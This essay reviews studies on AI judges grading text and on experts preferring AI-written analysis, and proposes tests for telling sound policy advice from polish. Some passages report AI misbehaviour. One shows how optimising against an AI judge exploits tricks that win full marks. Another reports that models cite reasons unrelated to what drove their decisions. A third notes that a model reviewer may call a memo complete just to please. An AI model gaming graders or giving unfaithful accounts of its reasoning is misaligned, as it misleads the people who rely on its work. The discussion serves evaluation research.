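The comparison with people was small. Three administrative assistants marked 47 essays, and three research assistants marked 48 biology answers. This comparison shows only that the AI grader can compete with non-experts. Dev and colleagues advise checking a grader against experts in the relevant field before using it.

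The results from RAND and Poland are easier to reconcile if one considers how much of a text's quality can be judged from the text alone. Experts grade school essays largely on clear structure and good sentences, so an AI judge can find most of what it needs on the page. In a legal judgment, a false citation looks just like a real one until someone checks it. Only part of a policy memo's quality can be judged from the text. A judge can see whether Memo A has a clear recommendation, but it would have to look beyond the memo to find out whether another city's charge really cost 18 million to collect.

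### Do AI judges agree with people, or with each other?

In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) tested 12 freely available models on 13,952 pairs of short arguments about 20 debate topics. Online workers had already compared the same pairs. The models judged each pair for logic, persuasiveness and contribution to resolving the disagreement, and each time could choose either argument or call a tie.

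The best model, with 70 billion parameters, agreed with the workers on 53% of pairs. Random guessing would have matched them on 36%, and always choosing the first argument would have matched them on about 47%. When the researchers turned the choices into rankings, the best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.48 with the human one.

Part of the shortfall probably comes from the human judgments. Only one worker judged each pair, so the choices are noisy, and the workers weren't experts in argument. A better judge might often be right to disagree with them.

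Agreement rates can be misleading. One mid-sized model agreed with the workers on about 43% of pairs, yet its ranking had a slightly negative correlation with theirs. It mostly picked the second argument, which the workers also picked about 40% of the time, so it matched many of their choices without being able to tell good arguments from bad. A small model from a different company agreed with the best model on up to 72% of pairs, but with people on only 50%. The two models may share a bias, or they may both be detecting real differences in quality that noise in the human choices obscures.

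The AI judges were at least consistent, changing their answers in fewer than 8% of cases when Ocampo and colleagues repeated the test. But a judge that always picks the longer memo would also be consistent, so consistency alone doesn't make a judge reliable, though an agency could easily assume it does.

AI judges don't always agree. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) had six commercial models use the same rubric to score laws and other policy documents on AI and digital markets. The rubric measures how much a text emphasises each of five goals, such as national security and competition, not how good the policy is. For the AI provisions of a US defence bill, Gemini 3 Pro gave national security a score of 71 out of 100, and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave it 39. Switching from Gemini to DeepSeek could therefore nearly halve a score without any change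 in the text.

The models agreed more on simpler questions. When Carvão and colleagues looked only at the main goal of each of 883 documents, two of the commercial models produced broadly similar totals for three of the five goals. It is unclear which of the models scored the defence bill correctly, because the researchers had no expert scores and instead compared the models with another automated system, which measures how similar a text is in meaning to each rubric item.

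### Why tests on ordinary texts aren't enough

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a judge's agreement with the gold standard on ordinary texts poorly predicted how reliable the judge remained once models were trained to score well with it.

Optimizing for a judge's scores exposes its rare mistakes. Suppose a judge grades perfectly, except that one draft in a thousand contains a trick that earns full marks whatever the draft's quality. If an agency tests this judge on 50 past memos, there is a 95% chance that none contains the trick and the judge looks flawless. If the agency then asks a model for 1,000 drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the trick and gets full marks. With only 16 drafts, the chance is 1.6%. Training a model on the judge's scores can be worse than selecting among drafts, because training reinforces the trick.

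The second reason is that optimization can break the correlation between polish and quality that made the judge look accurate. Suppose a judge responds only to polish, and that polish and quality have a correlation of 0.6 in ordinary memos because careful analysts also tend to write carefully. The judge's scores will then have a correlation of 0.6 with quality, about as high as the trained raters' correlation with the benchmark in Marcoci and colleagues' second experiment. If a language model then polishes every memo to the same standard, the judge will give them all the same score, regardless of quality.

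Both problems apply to human graders as well as AI judges, and the studies in this section don't test for either. Nobody selected the Polish judgments, school essays or debate arguments, or trained their writers, to please the graders who later marked them. New Zealand's policy papers come closest to an exception, since their writers could read the framework in advance.

A more relevant test would have the judge pick the best of many drafts of each memo. Experts would then mark the judge's picks and some randomly chosen drafts, without knowing which were which. If the experts preferred the judge's picks, and still did as the number of drafts rose from 16 to 1,000, an agency would have some reason to trust the judge to choose among up to 1,000 drafts of that kind of memo. The agency would need a separate test before using the judge's scores for training.

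## When AI-written analysis competes with experts' work, what wins and why?

Experts' analysis beat AI's in early comparisons, but in several blind comparisons since 2025, expert readers have preferred the AI text, once by three to one. These studies mostly measured what readers liked. They show that AI can produce analysis that experts rate as highly as their colleagues' work, but they provide much less evidence about whether people who rely on that analysis make better decisions.

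### Comparisons that the humans won

In *The End of the Policy Analyst?*, Safaei and Longo asked two panels of retired senior officials in Canada to rate briefing notes, which are similar to policy memos. A language model wrote some of the notes, people wrote others, and the rest were model drafts that people had edited. Only one panel knew that AI had been used. Safaei and Longo concluded that the model couldn't write useful notes on its own, but that its notes might supplement an analyst's work. Today's models are much stronger, so this result is mainly of historical interest.

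Australia's financial regulator had staff and an AI model summarise the same documents. Reviewers who didn't know AI was involved scored the human summaries 81% on a rubric and the AI summaries 47%, according to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*. The reviewers could check the summaries against the originals. The staff did much better at finding references to the regulator in a long document.

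In *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review*, a British trial, Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues (2025) compared two evidence reviews, which summarise research for policymakers. In early 2024, two junior researchers with similar experience and the same brief separately reviewed how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. One used no AI, while the other used GPT-4, Claude 2 and two AI search tools.

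The AI-assisted researcher finished a first draft in 63.5 hours, 36 hours faster than the researcher working without AI. But government officials judged the human draft stronger, and the AI-assisted draft then needed 27 hours of revision compared with 18 for the human one, which cut the overall time saving to 23%. Reviewers found the AI-assisted text stilted and repetitive, and one compared it to an undergraduate essay. The AI-assisted draft also tended to present each study's findings in isolation, while the human draft explained how they fitted together.

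Egan and colleagues judged the final versions similar in quality, but that is hard to verify. The two reviews had only 4 of their 38 studies in common, and nobody had a definitive list to check them against. Each review identified six ways technology affects growth, and the researchers counted four of these as similar in theme. In one of the four, the human review said that larger firms can more easily absorb the high cost of new technology, while the AI-assisted review said that new technology can lower costs, particularly for smaller firms. A minister deciding whether to subsidise small firms could draw opposite conclusions from these two points.

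The officials also knew which draft was which, and several reviewers said they were more suspicious of the AI-assisted one. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students rated the correctness of the same legal documents at 4.69 on average when they were labelled as human-written, but 4.21 when they were labelled as AI-written. Some of the British preference for the human draft may therefore come from the label, although the complaint about isolated findings points to a real weakness. There was also only one review of each kind, so the two researchers' abilities could account for much of the difference.

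A second British pilot, which ran until March 2025, also had lukewarm results. Avis, Ball and colleagues (2025) found in *AI and Rapid Evidence Reviews* that AI tools were useful for getting to know a subject but less effective at quickly producing valid information that a reader could verify.

### When experts ranked AI recommendations first

The result was different when experts ranked recommendations for China's social security system. In *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025) took ten papers from a leading Chinese journal, removed the policy recommendations, and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each write new ones from the remaining text. They had excluded papers with thin or overly general recommendations, so the original recommendations weren't obviously weak. Three experts read each paper and ranked the three sets of recommendations without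 knowing who had written them. Ke and colleagues set no ranking criteria because they didn't want a rubric to determine the result.

DeepSeek-R1 came first on nine of the ten papers and GPT-4o came last on nine, with the human researchers usually in between. Whether AI beat the experts therefore depended on the model.

The experts' comments help explain the ranking. They credited DeepSeek-R1 with comprehensive plans, specific measures and numerical targets. For delivery riders, it proposed reduced pension contributions for anyone earning less than 60% of the local average wage, fines of two to three times any unpaid contributions, and a three-stage timetable. The human researchers' proposals for riders were more general and had no timetable.

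But the experts also thought that DeepSeek-R1's proposals would generally cost more, meet more resistance and carry more risk than the human ones. The feasibility assessment in its plan for riders described the cost as controllable because more people would join the scheme, but included no estimate of the cost or of how many people would join. Memo A's case for the congestion charge has a similar gap. The experts may have had good reason to rank an ambitious plan first and leave the costing for later, but a government that adopted it would still have to find the money.

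The way Ke and colleagues disguised who wrote each text may also have affected the result. The models wrote in bullet points and the researchers in paragraphs, so DeepSeek-R1, one of the competing models, condensed the researchers' paragraphs into bullets, and people checked that the meaning hadn't changed. This made the texts look alike, but it probably removed some of the researchers' reasoning, including any explanation of why a cautious measure was better than a bold one.

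Poland's enterprise development agency, PARP (2024), compared two versions of a report on an evaluation conference. Experts helped write one version, using material from workshops with the participants, and an employee using generative AI wrote the other. The agency later published a guide to AI in policy evaluation, *Generatywna AI w badaniach* (Olejniczak, Batorski and Pokorski, 2025). According to Startup Digest's *Can AI Write Better Reports Than Experts?*, a blog post about the guide, assessors who didn't know who had written each version gave the AI version between 4.3 and 4.4 out of 5 in every category, and the experts' version between 3.8 and 4.1.

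Startup Digest calls the winning report AI-written, but a person worked on it too, so the result doesn't show that AI would have won alone. The assessors praised the report's clarity, coherence and completeness, which a reader can largely judge from the text. They would have needed to compare it with what people said at the conference to find out whether its account was fair.

In a related Polish experiment, 15 policy practitioners rated four ideas for reducing food waste, prepared with varying amounts of AI help. Olejniczak and Wojtowicz, in *Projektowanie behawioralne polityk publicznych*, concluded that AI can help designers produce coherent and convincing proposals. The ratings can't show which idea would reduce waste the most.

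### Sixteen law professors and 2,918 comparisons

In the most careful of these comparisons, *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 professors at American law schools who taught contract law from the same textbook. The professors supplied questions that students might ask after class, and the researchers selected 40. A quarter were about the policy behind a legal rule, such as why courts rarely award punitive damages for breach of contract. Each professor then answered ten questions that they hadn't written.

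Two Google systems from August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions. NotebookLM could consult the textbook. Both were told to avoid bullet points and write about 90 words, a typical length for the professors' own model answers. The professors then saw anonymous answers in pairs and chose the one from each pair that they would rather give a student.

The 16 judges chose the AI answer over a colleague's about 75% of the time. Every judge preferred the AI answers overall, with the lowest rate at 56%. Only the best of the professors did about as well as the AI.

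The judges also flagged 3.5% of the AI answers and 12.1% of their colleagues' answers as likely to harm a student's learning. The rate for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%, so the AI was about as safe as the best of them and much safer than the worst. The flags are opinions, not verified errors, but the judges taught the subject and would have recognised many mistakes without looking anything up.

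### Were the AI answers simply better?

Much of the evidence suggests that judges were responding to the quality of the answers. The AI did about equally well on questions with and without a clear answer. The professors whose own answers had won most often were no less likely than the others to pick the AI's answers. Judges were also more likely to pick a colleague's answer when other judges had rated that colleague highly, so they weren't just choosing whatever sounded like AI.

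Salinas and colleagues also tested whether style could explain the preference. They measured seven features, including length, structure, confident tone and ease of reading, and estimated how each affected the choice. Length had the largest effect. If two answers were otherwise alike, making one longer by one standard deviation would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 65%. Structure and confident tone made no detectable difference, and answers that were easier to read did slightly worse. The AI still won more often than the seven features predicted.

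This makes it unlikely that length or layout alone produced the result. But the measures counted words and phrases regardless of meaning, so they could have missed subtler polish, such as a smooth explanation that avoids the hard part of a question.

The harm flags account for only a small part of the AI's lead. Suppose that judges always rejected a flagged answer when the other had no flag, and otherwise tossed a coin. The AI would then have won

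0.5 + (0.121 - 0.035) / 2 = 0.54

or 54% of the time. The other 21 percentage points must come from choices between answers that were both acceptable, or both bad. Smaller mistakes, clearer explanations and superficial polish could all have influenced those choices, and the data can't fully separate them.

The researchers also asked the professors to spend no more than three minutes on each answer and to avoid doing research. Those conditions are fairly close to a conversation after class, and the result shows that students could get good quick answers from AI. It is weaker evidence about policy memos, which an analyst may spend days or weeks on. Professors with an afternoon and a library might have beaten the AI, though a newer model given the same time might also have done better.

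Salinas and colleagues used an AI judge to compare newer models. The judge had agreed with the majority of professors about as often as the most typical professor did. It ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and placed every model above the average professor. The researchers trust the general pattern more than the exact order, since AI judges can favour longer answers.

### Newer tests and imperfect blinding

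Later studies found a preference for AI in documents that take longer than three minutes to write. In *MedCaseAgent* (2026), 32 experienced clinicians each compared five pairs of reports on medical cases, with one report in each pair written by an AI system and the other published by doctors. The clinicians more often chose the AI report as stronger. Published reports have usually been through several drafts, so haste is unlikely to explain this result.

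*Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026) compared plans for storing and sharing research data. As in the Chinese study, the results depended on the model. In this study, 21 experts rated a GPT model's plan significantly higher than a human-written sample from the US National Institutes of Health, but rated a Llama model's plan no differently from the human one.

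Only 3 of the 21 experts recognised the GPT plan as machine-written, so knowing the author can't have influenced many of them. Blinding worked less well in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), where four expert reviewers correctly identified 79% of AI-written research proposals and 72% of human ones. Removing the names from a memo may therefore not hide whether AI wrote it. If readers who recognise AI writing mark it down, as the lawyers did when they saw a label, a supposedly blind test will understate how much they would otherwise have liked it.

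### A tool that examiners liked

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared users' opinions of an AI tool with its measured effects in a randomized trial in Colorado. The state's examiners decide whether people who have left a job qualify for unemployment benefits. If the worker and the employer disagree about what happened, the examiner sends them follow-up questions. The researchers built a tool that suggests topics and drafts these questions. It used a small Llama 3 model because the claims data had to stay on the state's own secure system.

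Eight examiners wrote questions for past claims, using the tool in some weeks and not in others. Whether they started with or without it was chosen at random. Six reviewers from the state's quality team and senior management then compared questionnaires for the same claim without knowing whether the tool had been used.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Examiners' opinion | All eight found the tool useful, and six would use it regularly |
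| Drafting time | 4 seconds shorter with the tool, which could easily be chance |
| Length | 4.3 questions with the tool, 3.8 without |
| Quality of questionnaires with and without the tool | Reviewers had no clear preference |
| Tool's unedited draft compared with the questionnaire originally sent | Reviewers preferred the tool's draft 54% of the time and the original 31% |
| Unaided examiner's draft compared with the questionnaire originally sent | Reviewers preferred the new draft 56% of the time and the original 26% |

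The examiners liked the tool, but it made no measurable difference to the average quality of their work or the time it took. They probably liked it partly because it produced a decent draft within seconds, and they couldn't compare that draft with the questionnaire they would have written without it. On complicated claims, editing the draft took as much time as they saved by not writing it. Only half of them thought the tool saved time, so as a group they weren't badly mistaken about that. They may also have valued having less tedious work to do, which is a benefit even if the questions don't improve.

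Comparing the tool with past work would have been misleading too. Its drafts beat the questionnaires the state had originally sent, but so did the questionnaires examiners wrote without the tool during the trial. These examiners may have been unusually skilled. They also had no backlog and knew that someone would check their work. Without a control group, the state could have credited the tool with an improvement that came from better working conditions.

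The tool may have helped some people. Two examiners said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and reviewers strongly preferred the questionnaires those two wrote with it. Their work had been weaker than their colleagues' without the tool, but the gap disappeared when they used it. Two people are too few to establish this, and a small benefit for everyone is also possible because the study included only eight. The model was also far weaker than those available in late 2026, so a newer one might do better.

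A fair baseline is also hard to find in the other comparisons. The Chinese researchers were writing for a journal, and the law professors had three minutes, so neither text shows what an expert could do when asked to write the best possible advice for a particular decision-maker. The British trial gave both researchers the same task and ample time, and officials preferred the human draft, but it used models from early 2024. These studies can't show how much of the later preference for AI came from better models and how much from less favourable conditions for the experts.

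### Preferences, errors and decisions

The table covers the main comparisons from government and law, along with a study of tutoring that measured results directly.

| Study | Preference or rating | Errors | Decisions or outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safaei and Longo | Machine notes not useful alone | Not measured separately | Not measured |
| Egan and colleagues | Human first draft preferred; final versions similar | A few examples, no error rate | Not measured |
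| Ke and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 first, GPT-4o last | Experts' comments on weaknesses | Not measured |
| PARP | AI-assisted report rated higher | No error rate reported | None reported |
| Salinas and colleagues | AI preferred about 75% of the time | Fewer harm flags for AI | Not measured |
| Magesh and colleagues | No clear preference between questionnaires | Not measured separately | Drafting time only |
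| *StudentBench* (2026) | Experts ranked AI tutors | Students' disputes over answers | Equal learning gains from AI and human tutors |

None of the policy or legal comparisons measured the quality of decisions. Even the Colorado trial measured "quality" by which questionnaire the reviewers would rather send. The researchers didn't follow the claims to see whether better questions led to more accurate rulings on benefits. They suggest that future trials track appeals and the number of rounds of questions.

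*StudentBench* could measure results because its students were preparing for the GRE, an American exam for graduate school applicants. It also offers some support for trusting experts' preferences. Students tended to dispute fewer answers from the AI tutors whose practice problems experts preferred. A disputed answer isn't necessarily wrong, but the pattern suggests the experts were responding to more than presentation.

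Readers could still prefer the policy memos that give worse advice. Suppose a council gets one memo from an AI and one from an analyst on each of 100 decisions, and prefers the AI's memo 75 times. Both memos recommend the same option on 90 of the decisions. On the other 10, the analyst recommends the better option six times and the AI four times. The council would make two more good decisions by always following the analyst than by always following the AI. If the six and the four were reversed, it would do better to follow the AI, but its preference for the AI's memos would be 75% in either case.

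## How can an expert tell better analysis from better presentation?

An expert can test whether a memo's advice follows from its evidence without waiting to see how the policy turns out. The table lists six tests, from quickest to slowest, with rough guesses at how long each would take for a short memo. Nobody seems to have tried the full set on policy memos. A writer who knows about a test can learn to pass it, so using several is safer.

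| Test | Time | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Put both memos in the same plain format | Under an hour | Experiments with AI judges |
| Delete each consideration | An hour | Reasoned proposal |
| Change a decisive fact | Minutes if a model can rewrite the memo, an afternoon if a person must | Experiments with AI models' answers and decisions |
| Trace the main claims to their sources | Half a day or more | Reasoned proposal, with indirect evidence from a legal exam |
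| Look for omissions | A day, with two outside experts | Reasoned proposal |
| Score the forecasts | Months or years | Established in forecasting, untried on graded memos |

In the examples below, Memo A's author strongly recommends the congestion charge, and gives its revenue (20 million a year) and the cost of collecting it (18 million) several pages apart. Memo B's author subtracts the cost from the revenue, which leaves 2 million, and recommends higher parking prices instead because they would bring in 6 million.

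### Put both memos in the same plain format

The expert first reduces each memo to its recommendation, its claims and the weight it gives them.

| | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Introduce the charge | Raise parking prices |
| Confidence | Strong | 70% chance that the charge would net under 5 million |
| Claims with a size | Revenue of 20 million, collection cost of 18 million | The same two, a net gain of 2 million, and 6 million from parking |
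| Claims without a size | Cleaner air, worried shopkeepers, effects on low-income drivers | None |
| Weights | None | Only revenue counts |
| What would change the advice | Nothing given | Collection for under 14 million |

Without its headings and careful tone, Memo A has nothing connecting its recommendation to its claims. The format also exposes Memo B's main weakness, that it considers only money.

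A plain format matters most when the judge is an AI. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five AI judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and bullet points. A fair judge would have called every pair a tie. Instead, the share of pairs in which the judge preferred formatting exceeded the share in which it preferred prose by 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

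Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. This suggests the formatting did little to help readers. But two people are a small sample, and the people in the paired-rewrite experiment liked structure nearly as much as the models did, so a human panel may also need to see the answers in plain format.

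Whoever condenses the memos can distort them. In the Chinese social security study, one of the competing models condensed the human researchers' paragraphs and probably removed some of their reasoning. A neutral editor should condense the memos instead, and each author should check the shortened version of their own memo.

The plain format also doesn't help a grader who can't follow the argument. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 answers by real maths students that an AI judge had mismarked by at least two points, and rewrote them in a standard format without changing the reasoning. The marks for 88.9% of them were still at least two points out.

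A writer could prepare for this test by giving everything a weight, such as "air quality: high priority". The next two tests can show whether the weights affect the advice.

### Delete each consideration

The expert crosses out each consideration in turn and asks whether the advice would change. In Memo A it never does. The memo still reads as a strong recommendation for the charge without any one of its paragraphs on air quality, shopkeepers and the cost of collection.

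If you cross out the cost of collection in Memo B, the argument fails, because the charge then seems to raise 20 million, compared with 6 million from parking. Crossing out the 70% forecast leaves the recommendation intact but makes it harder to tell how sure the analyst is.

This test finds padding, as well as important facts that the author never used. It can also make a useful point look like padding. Suppose the charge would barely pay for itself and the council also has no legal power to introduce it. Either reason is enough to reject the charge, so deleting only one doesn't change the advice. The expert should also delete reasons in pairs when they support the same conclusion. Some paragraphs are worth keeping even if they don't affect the advice, such as one that helps a minister answer shopkeepers' questions.

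A writer can make every paragraph sound essential with phrases like "largely because of air quality". If a model wrote the memo, the expert can check whether such a phrase is true by removing the air quality figures from the model's instructions and having it write the memo several more times, since drafts vary. If a person wrote it, the expert has to rely on judgment.

### Change a decisive fact

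Suppose the expert cuts the collection cost from 18 million to 8 million. The charge now nets 12 million, twice what parking prices would bring in. Memo B's author should switch to recommending the charge and drop the forecast that it will probably net less than 5 million. Memo A's author should become more confident in the charge, but was already strongly in favour when collection took nine-tenths of the revenue.

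Memo A's recommendation is right, at least on revenue, when collection costs 8 million, so the expert should also test it at a higher cost. At 25 million, the charge loses 5 million a year. An author who still recommends it may be paying for emptier streets, which is a legitimate choice, but the council should be able to see the loss in the memo. The test is most precise near the break-even point. The charge raises more money than parking prices do only if collection costs less than 14 million, so an analyst who cares only about revenue should prefer the charge at 13 million and parking prices at 15 million.

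Rewording the same facts shouldn't change the advice. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) reports tests of a model that answers questions from supplied evidence. The model correctly kept its answer after 92% of paraphrases, but responded correctly to only 69% of edits that changed the meaning. A reviewer who tested only paraphrases would have overestimated the model's reliability.

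Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, changed facts in decisions made by GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model had to choose whether to launch a system immediately, such as one for detecting fraud, or to inspect the safety evidence first. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. If p is the probability of a problem that would make the launch fail, and inspection costs c points, then inspecting gains an average of

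150p − c

When inspecting the evidence deducts 30 points, it loses 15 points on average if the probability is 10% and gains 75 if it is 70%. The probability should therefore strongly affect whether a model inspects, at least for problems serious enough to make a launch fail. But raising it from 10% to 70% increased any model's inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points. Severity had a much larger effect. For example, o3 inspected the evidence 15% of the time when the possible harm was negligible and 89% of the time when it was high.

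The models' explanations gave a different impression, since nearly all of them cited expected value, which depends on probability. Tafveez also edited individual cases in which a model had chosen not to inspect. Removing the cost changed the decision in at least 91% of the selected cases for every model. Raising the probability to 70% changed it in 66% of cases for Opus 4.8, but in only 9% to 30% for the other three. The models often cited the probability even when it had little effect, and they rarely mentioned changes in how the evidence was presented that had altered close decisions.

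The result comes from decisions about launching systems, so applying it to memos is an inference. But it suggests that the reasons in an AI-written memo are a poor guide to what produced the recommendation. Asking the model to explain itself may not help, since the explanation may have the same flaw. Changing the facts and having the model write the memo again gives better evidence.

A model can also accept the facts it is given too readily. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the real treatments in clinical trial reports with nonsense words, unrelated medicines, objects such as bowling balls, or poisons. The nine models they tested mostly accepted the results as if the treatments were real. Telling the models to be sceptical raised no model's share of "uncertain" answers by more than 13 percentage points on average. Most of the models were small or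 fairly old, but size made little difference.

A writer could pass the basic version of this test by following whatever number it gets. To catch that, the expert can include an absurd figure, such as a cost of 8,000 a year to collect the charge across a whole city, and see whether the writer questions it.

### Trace the main claims to their sources

Memo B could pass the first three tests with made-up figures, so the expert needs to check the claims the advice depends on. The expert can start by working out how wrong each claim would have to be to reverse the advice. The table changes one figure at a time and assumes that only revenue matters.

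| Figure in Memo B | Value | The charge wins if the true figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the charge | 20 million | Above 24 million |
| Cost of collection | 18 million | Below 14 million |
| Revenue from parking prices | 6 million | Below 2 million |

The expert doesn't have to confirm that collection would cost exactly 18 million, only that it would cost more than 14 million. The accounts of several cities with similar systems might establish that, though one contractor's quote might not.

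It is hard to know which of Memo A's claims to check first, because the recommendation doesn't clearly depend on any one of them. If a memo makes 40 claims and 4 are false, a reviewer who checks 5 at random has only a 43% chance of finding a false one, and that claim may not matter to the recommendation. It is better to ask Memo A's author which two or three facts would change their mind, then check those.

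The Polish legal exam gives this test some indirect support, since even the human examiners needed a closer reading to find the models' errors.

Tracing sources catches false figures and misquoted studies, but it misses selective use of accurate evidence. In Stone's drug-testing example, a memo that cited only the Washington study would pass this check. A writer who expects source checks can learn to cite only real studies that support the recommendation, so the expert should also look for the best evidence against the recommendation.

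### Look for omissions

If a reviewer says that Memo B ignores traffic, anyone can search the memo to check and then estimate whether the omission matters. The charge would bring in 2 to 4 million a year less than parking prices, depending on how likely a cheaper collection system is. If the council would pay more than that for less traffic, taking traffic into account would reverse the memo's advice.

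Nobody can confirm a reviewer's claim that nothing is missing from a memo, because the claim covers every possible consideration, including ones nobody has thought of. The same problem arises when the reviewer is a model. A person can verify a real gap that the model names and give it credit, but if it reports that the memo is complete, nobody can tell whether it searched thoroughly, barely searched or gave the answer most likely to please.

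An expert can still get a rough idea of how much is missing. Suppose two experts each list the important considerations before reading either memo. One lists 12 and the other lists 10, with 8 in common, so they have 14 between them. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of animal populations. The second expert found 8 of the first expert's 12 items, or two-thirds. If the second expert also found two-thirds of everything that matters, the total is

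12 × 10 / 8 = 15

so they have probably both missed one. The estimate will be too low if the experts have similar backgrounds and therefore miss the same things. It can't prove that a list is complete.

Memo A might cover most of the 14 items and Memo B only two or three. But Memo A's worst omission is the comparison of the 18 million with the 20 million, which might not appear on a list of topics. The experts should therefore list the comparisons the decision requires as well as the topics.

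A writer can pass a simple version of this test by mentioning every consideration, which presence criteria already encourage. To prevent that, the expert can count a consideration as covered only if the memo gives its size or explains why it wouldn't change the advice.

### Score the forecasts

Once the results are in, the expert can score any forecasts in the memo. The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

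Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. If the council introduces the charge and net revenue stays under 5 million, Memo B's 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If net revenue is higher, it scores 0.49. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Nobody can score Memo A's warning that the scheme "may face cost pressures", because it gives no probability and doesn't define cost pressures.

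The Brier score, where lower is better, also removes the incentive to sound too sure. If the true chance is 70%, a 70% forecast scores 0.21 on average. A 95% forecast scores 0.27, which is worse than always forecasting 50%.

A single score reveals little because luck affects it so much. Suppose an analyst's 70% forecasts come true only half the time. The analyst still has a 19% chance of getting at least four out of five right, but only a 6% chance of getting at least 14 out of 20 right.

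The council can score Memo B's forecast only if it rejects the memo's advice. The author could fix this by adding a forecast about the recommended option, such as an 80% chance that parking prices bring in at least 5 million in the first year. The author could also estimate the chance that a contractor offers to collect the charge for less than 14 million, which the council could check before it decides by asking for bids.

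Brier scores measure whether probabilities are accurate, but not whether the writer forecast the right things or weighed them well. A writer could get excellent scores by forecasting near-certainties, such as by giving a 99% chance that the council will meet next year. So the expert should choose the questions and compare writers only on forecasts of the same events.

### Rating arguments without an answer key

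Several of these tests require someone to judge how much a point matters. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) studied how well people and models make such judgments on questions with no available answer and no agreed method for finding one. They argue that rating an argument is easier than settling the question it addresses. Their dataset contains 951 critiques, about half written by models, of positions in ethics, politics, AI safety and other subjects. Human experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales.

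| Scale | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | The share of the critique that is true |
| Clarity | Whether a reader who makes an effort can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | The share of the critique that contributes nothing to an argument |
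| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Multiplying a critique's centrality by its strength gives the extent to which it refutes the position. Suppose someone objects that the congestion charge would net only 2 million a year. The objection might have a centrality of 0.9 if Memo A's author wants the charge mainly for its revenue, but 0.2 if the main aim is emptier streets. The objection is equally true in both cases, but at full strength it would refute 90% of the position in the first and only 20% in the second.

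Under the rubric, style does not affect the strength rating. "This is wrong for the following reasons" gets the same rating as "this may be wrong for the following reasons". A complaint that an author ignores "nuanced complexities" adds nothing unless it explains what they are. Pointing out only that a policy could have downsides adds no strength, because supporters of the policy already know that. Cooper and colleagues call such a point "priced in". Many of Memo A's caveats are priced in, since every councillor knows that costs can rise.

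A clear, concise argument can still fail, as one example shows. The position is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The objection in one critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique full marks for clarity and found nothing unnecessary in it, but their overall ratings were 0, 0 and 0.05. The first premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. The hidden moral claim is in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Claude Opus 4 missed this and gave the critique 0.9.

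To measure agreement, four people rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated some of them. Cooper and colleagues combined the differences on the various scales into one error measure, where 0 is perfect agreement.

| Ratings | Average difference from the group's final average |
|---|---|
| Raters' first ratings | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Raters' final ratings, after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

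The discussion took seven or eight hours of meetings, but much of the improvement may be possible without it. Emery Cooper, who rated nearly all of the dataset, reduced her difference from 0.123 to 0.077 by rechecking her own ratings before the discussion. She could also see AI ratings then, though she felt they helped little compared with the rechecking. The final average isn't an independent measure of truth, because the raters had spent hours trying to persuade each other. They still disagreed strongly about three critiques, one of them because they couldn't agree how far its point had already been taken into account.

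GPT-5 did best of the models. Its error in ranking critiques of the same position was less than half that of random guessing (0.080 against 0.173). Newer models generally did better, so models from late 2026 may be closer to the human raters. Extra reasoning before rating made little difference. Cooper and colleagues suspect this is because developers train reasoning mainly on maths and coding, where answers are easy to check.

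A judge could earn credit on this dataset just by recognising the style of the long critiques that the researchers wrote themselves, because that style was distinctive and those critiques were almost always strong. The raters couldn't see who wrote each critique, but they could often tell when a model had written it.

### Is AI-written analysis worse?

An expert who recognises AI prose learns who or what wrote the words, but still has to check whether the analysis is sound. One example comes from British politics in 2026, when Andy Burnham was about to become prime minister and people were looking for clues to his economic plans.

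Louise Haigh, an MP close to Burnham, published an article on economic policy. According to The New World's *Has Burnham ally Haigh been caught out using AI?*, the detection tool Pangram attributed only 6% of it to her. The article's last sentence contained what looked like a leftover instruction to replace one phrase with another. Archie Hall, the Economist journalist who drew attention to this, criticised her for not disclosing the use of AI but didn't doubt that the ideas were hers.

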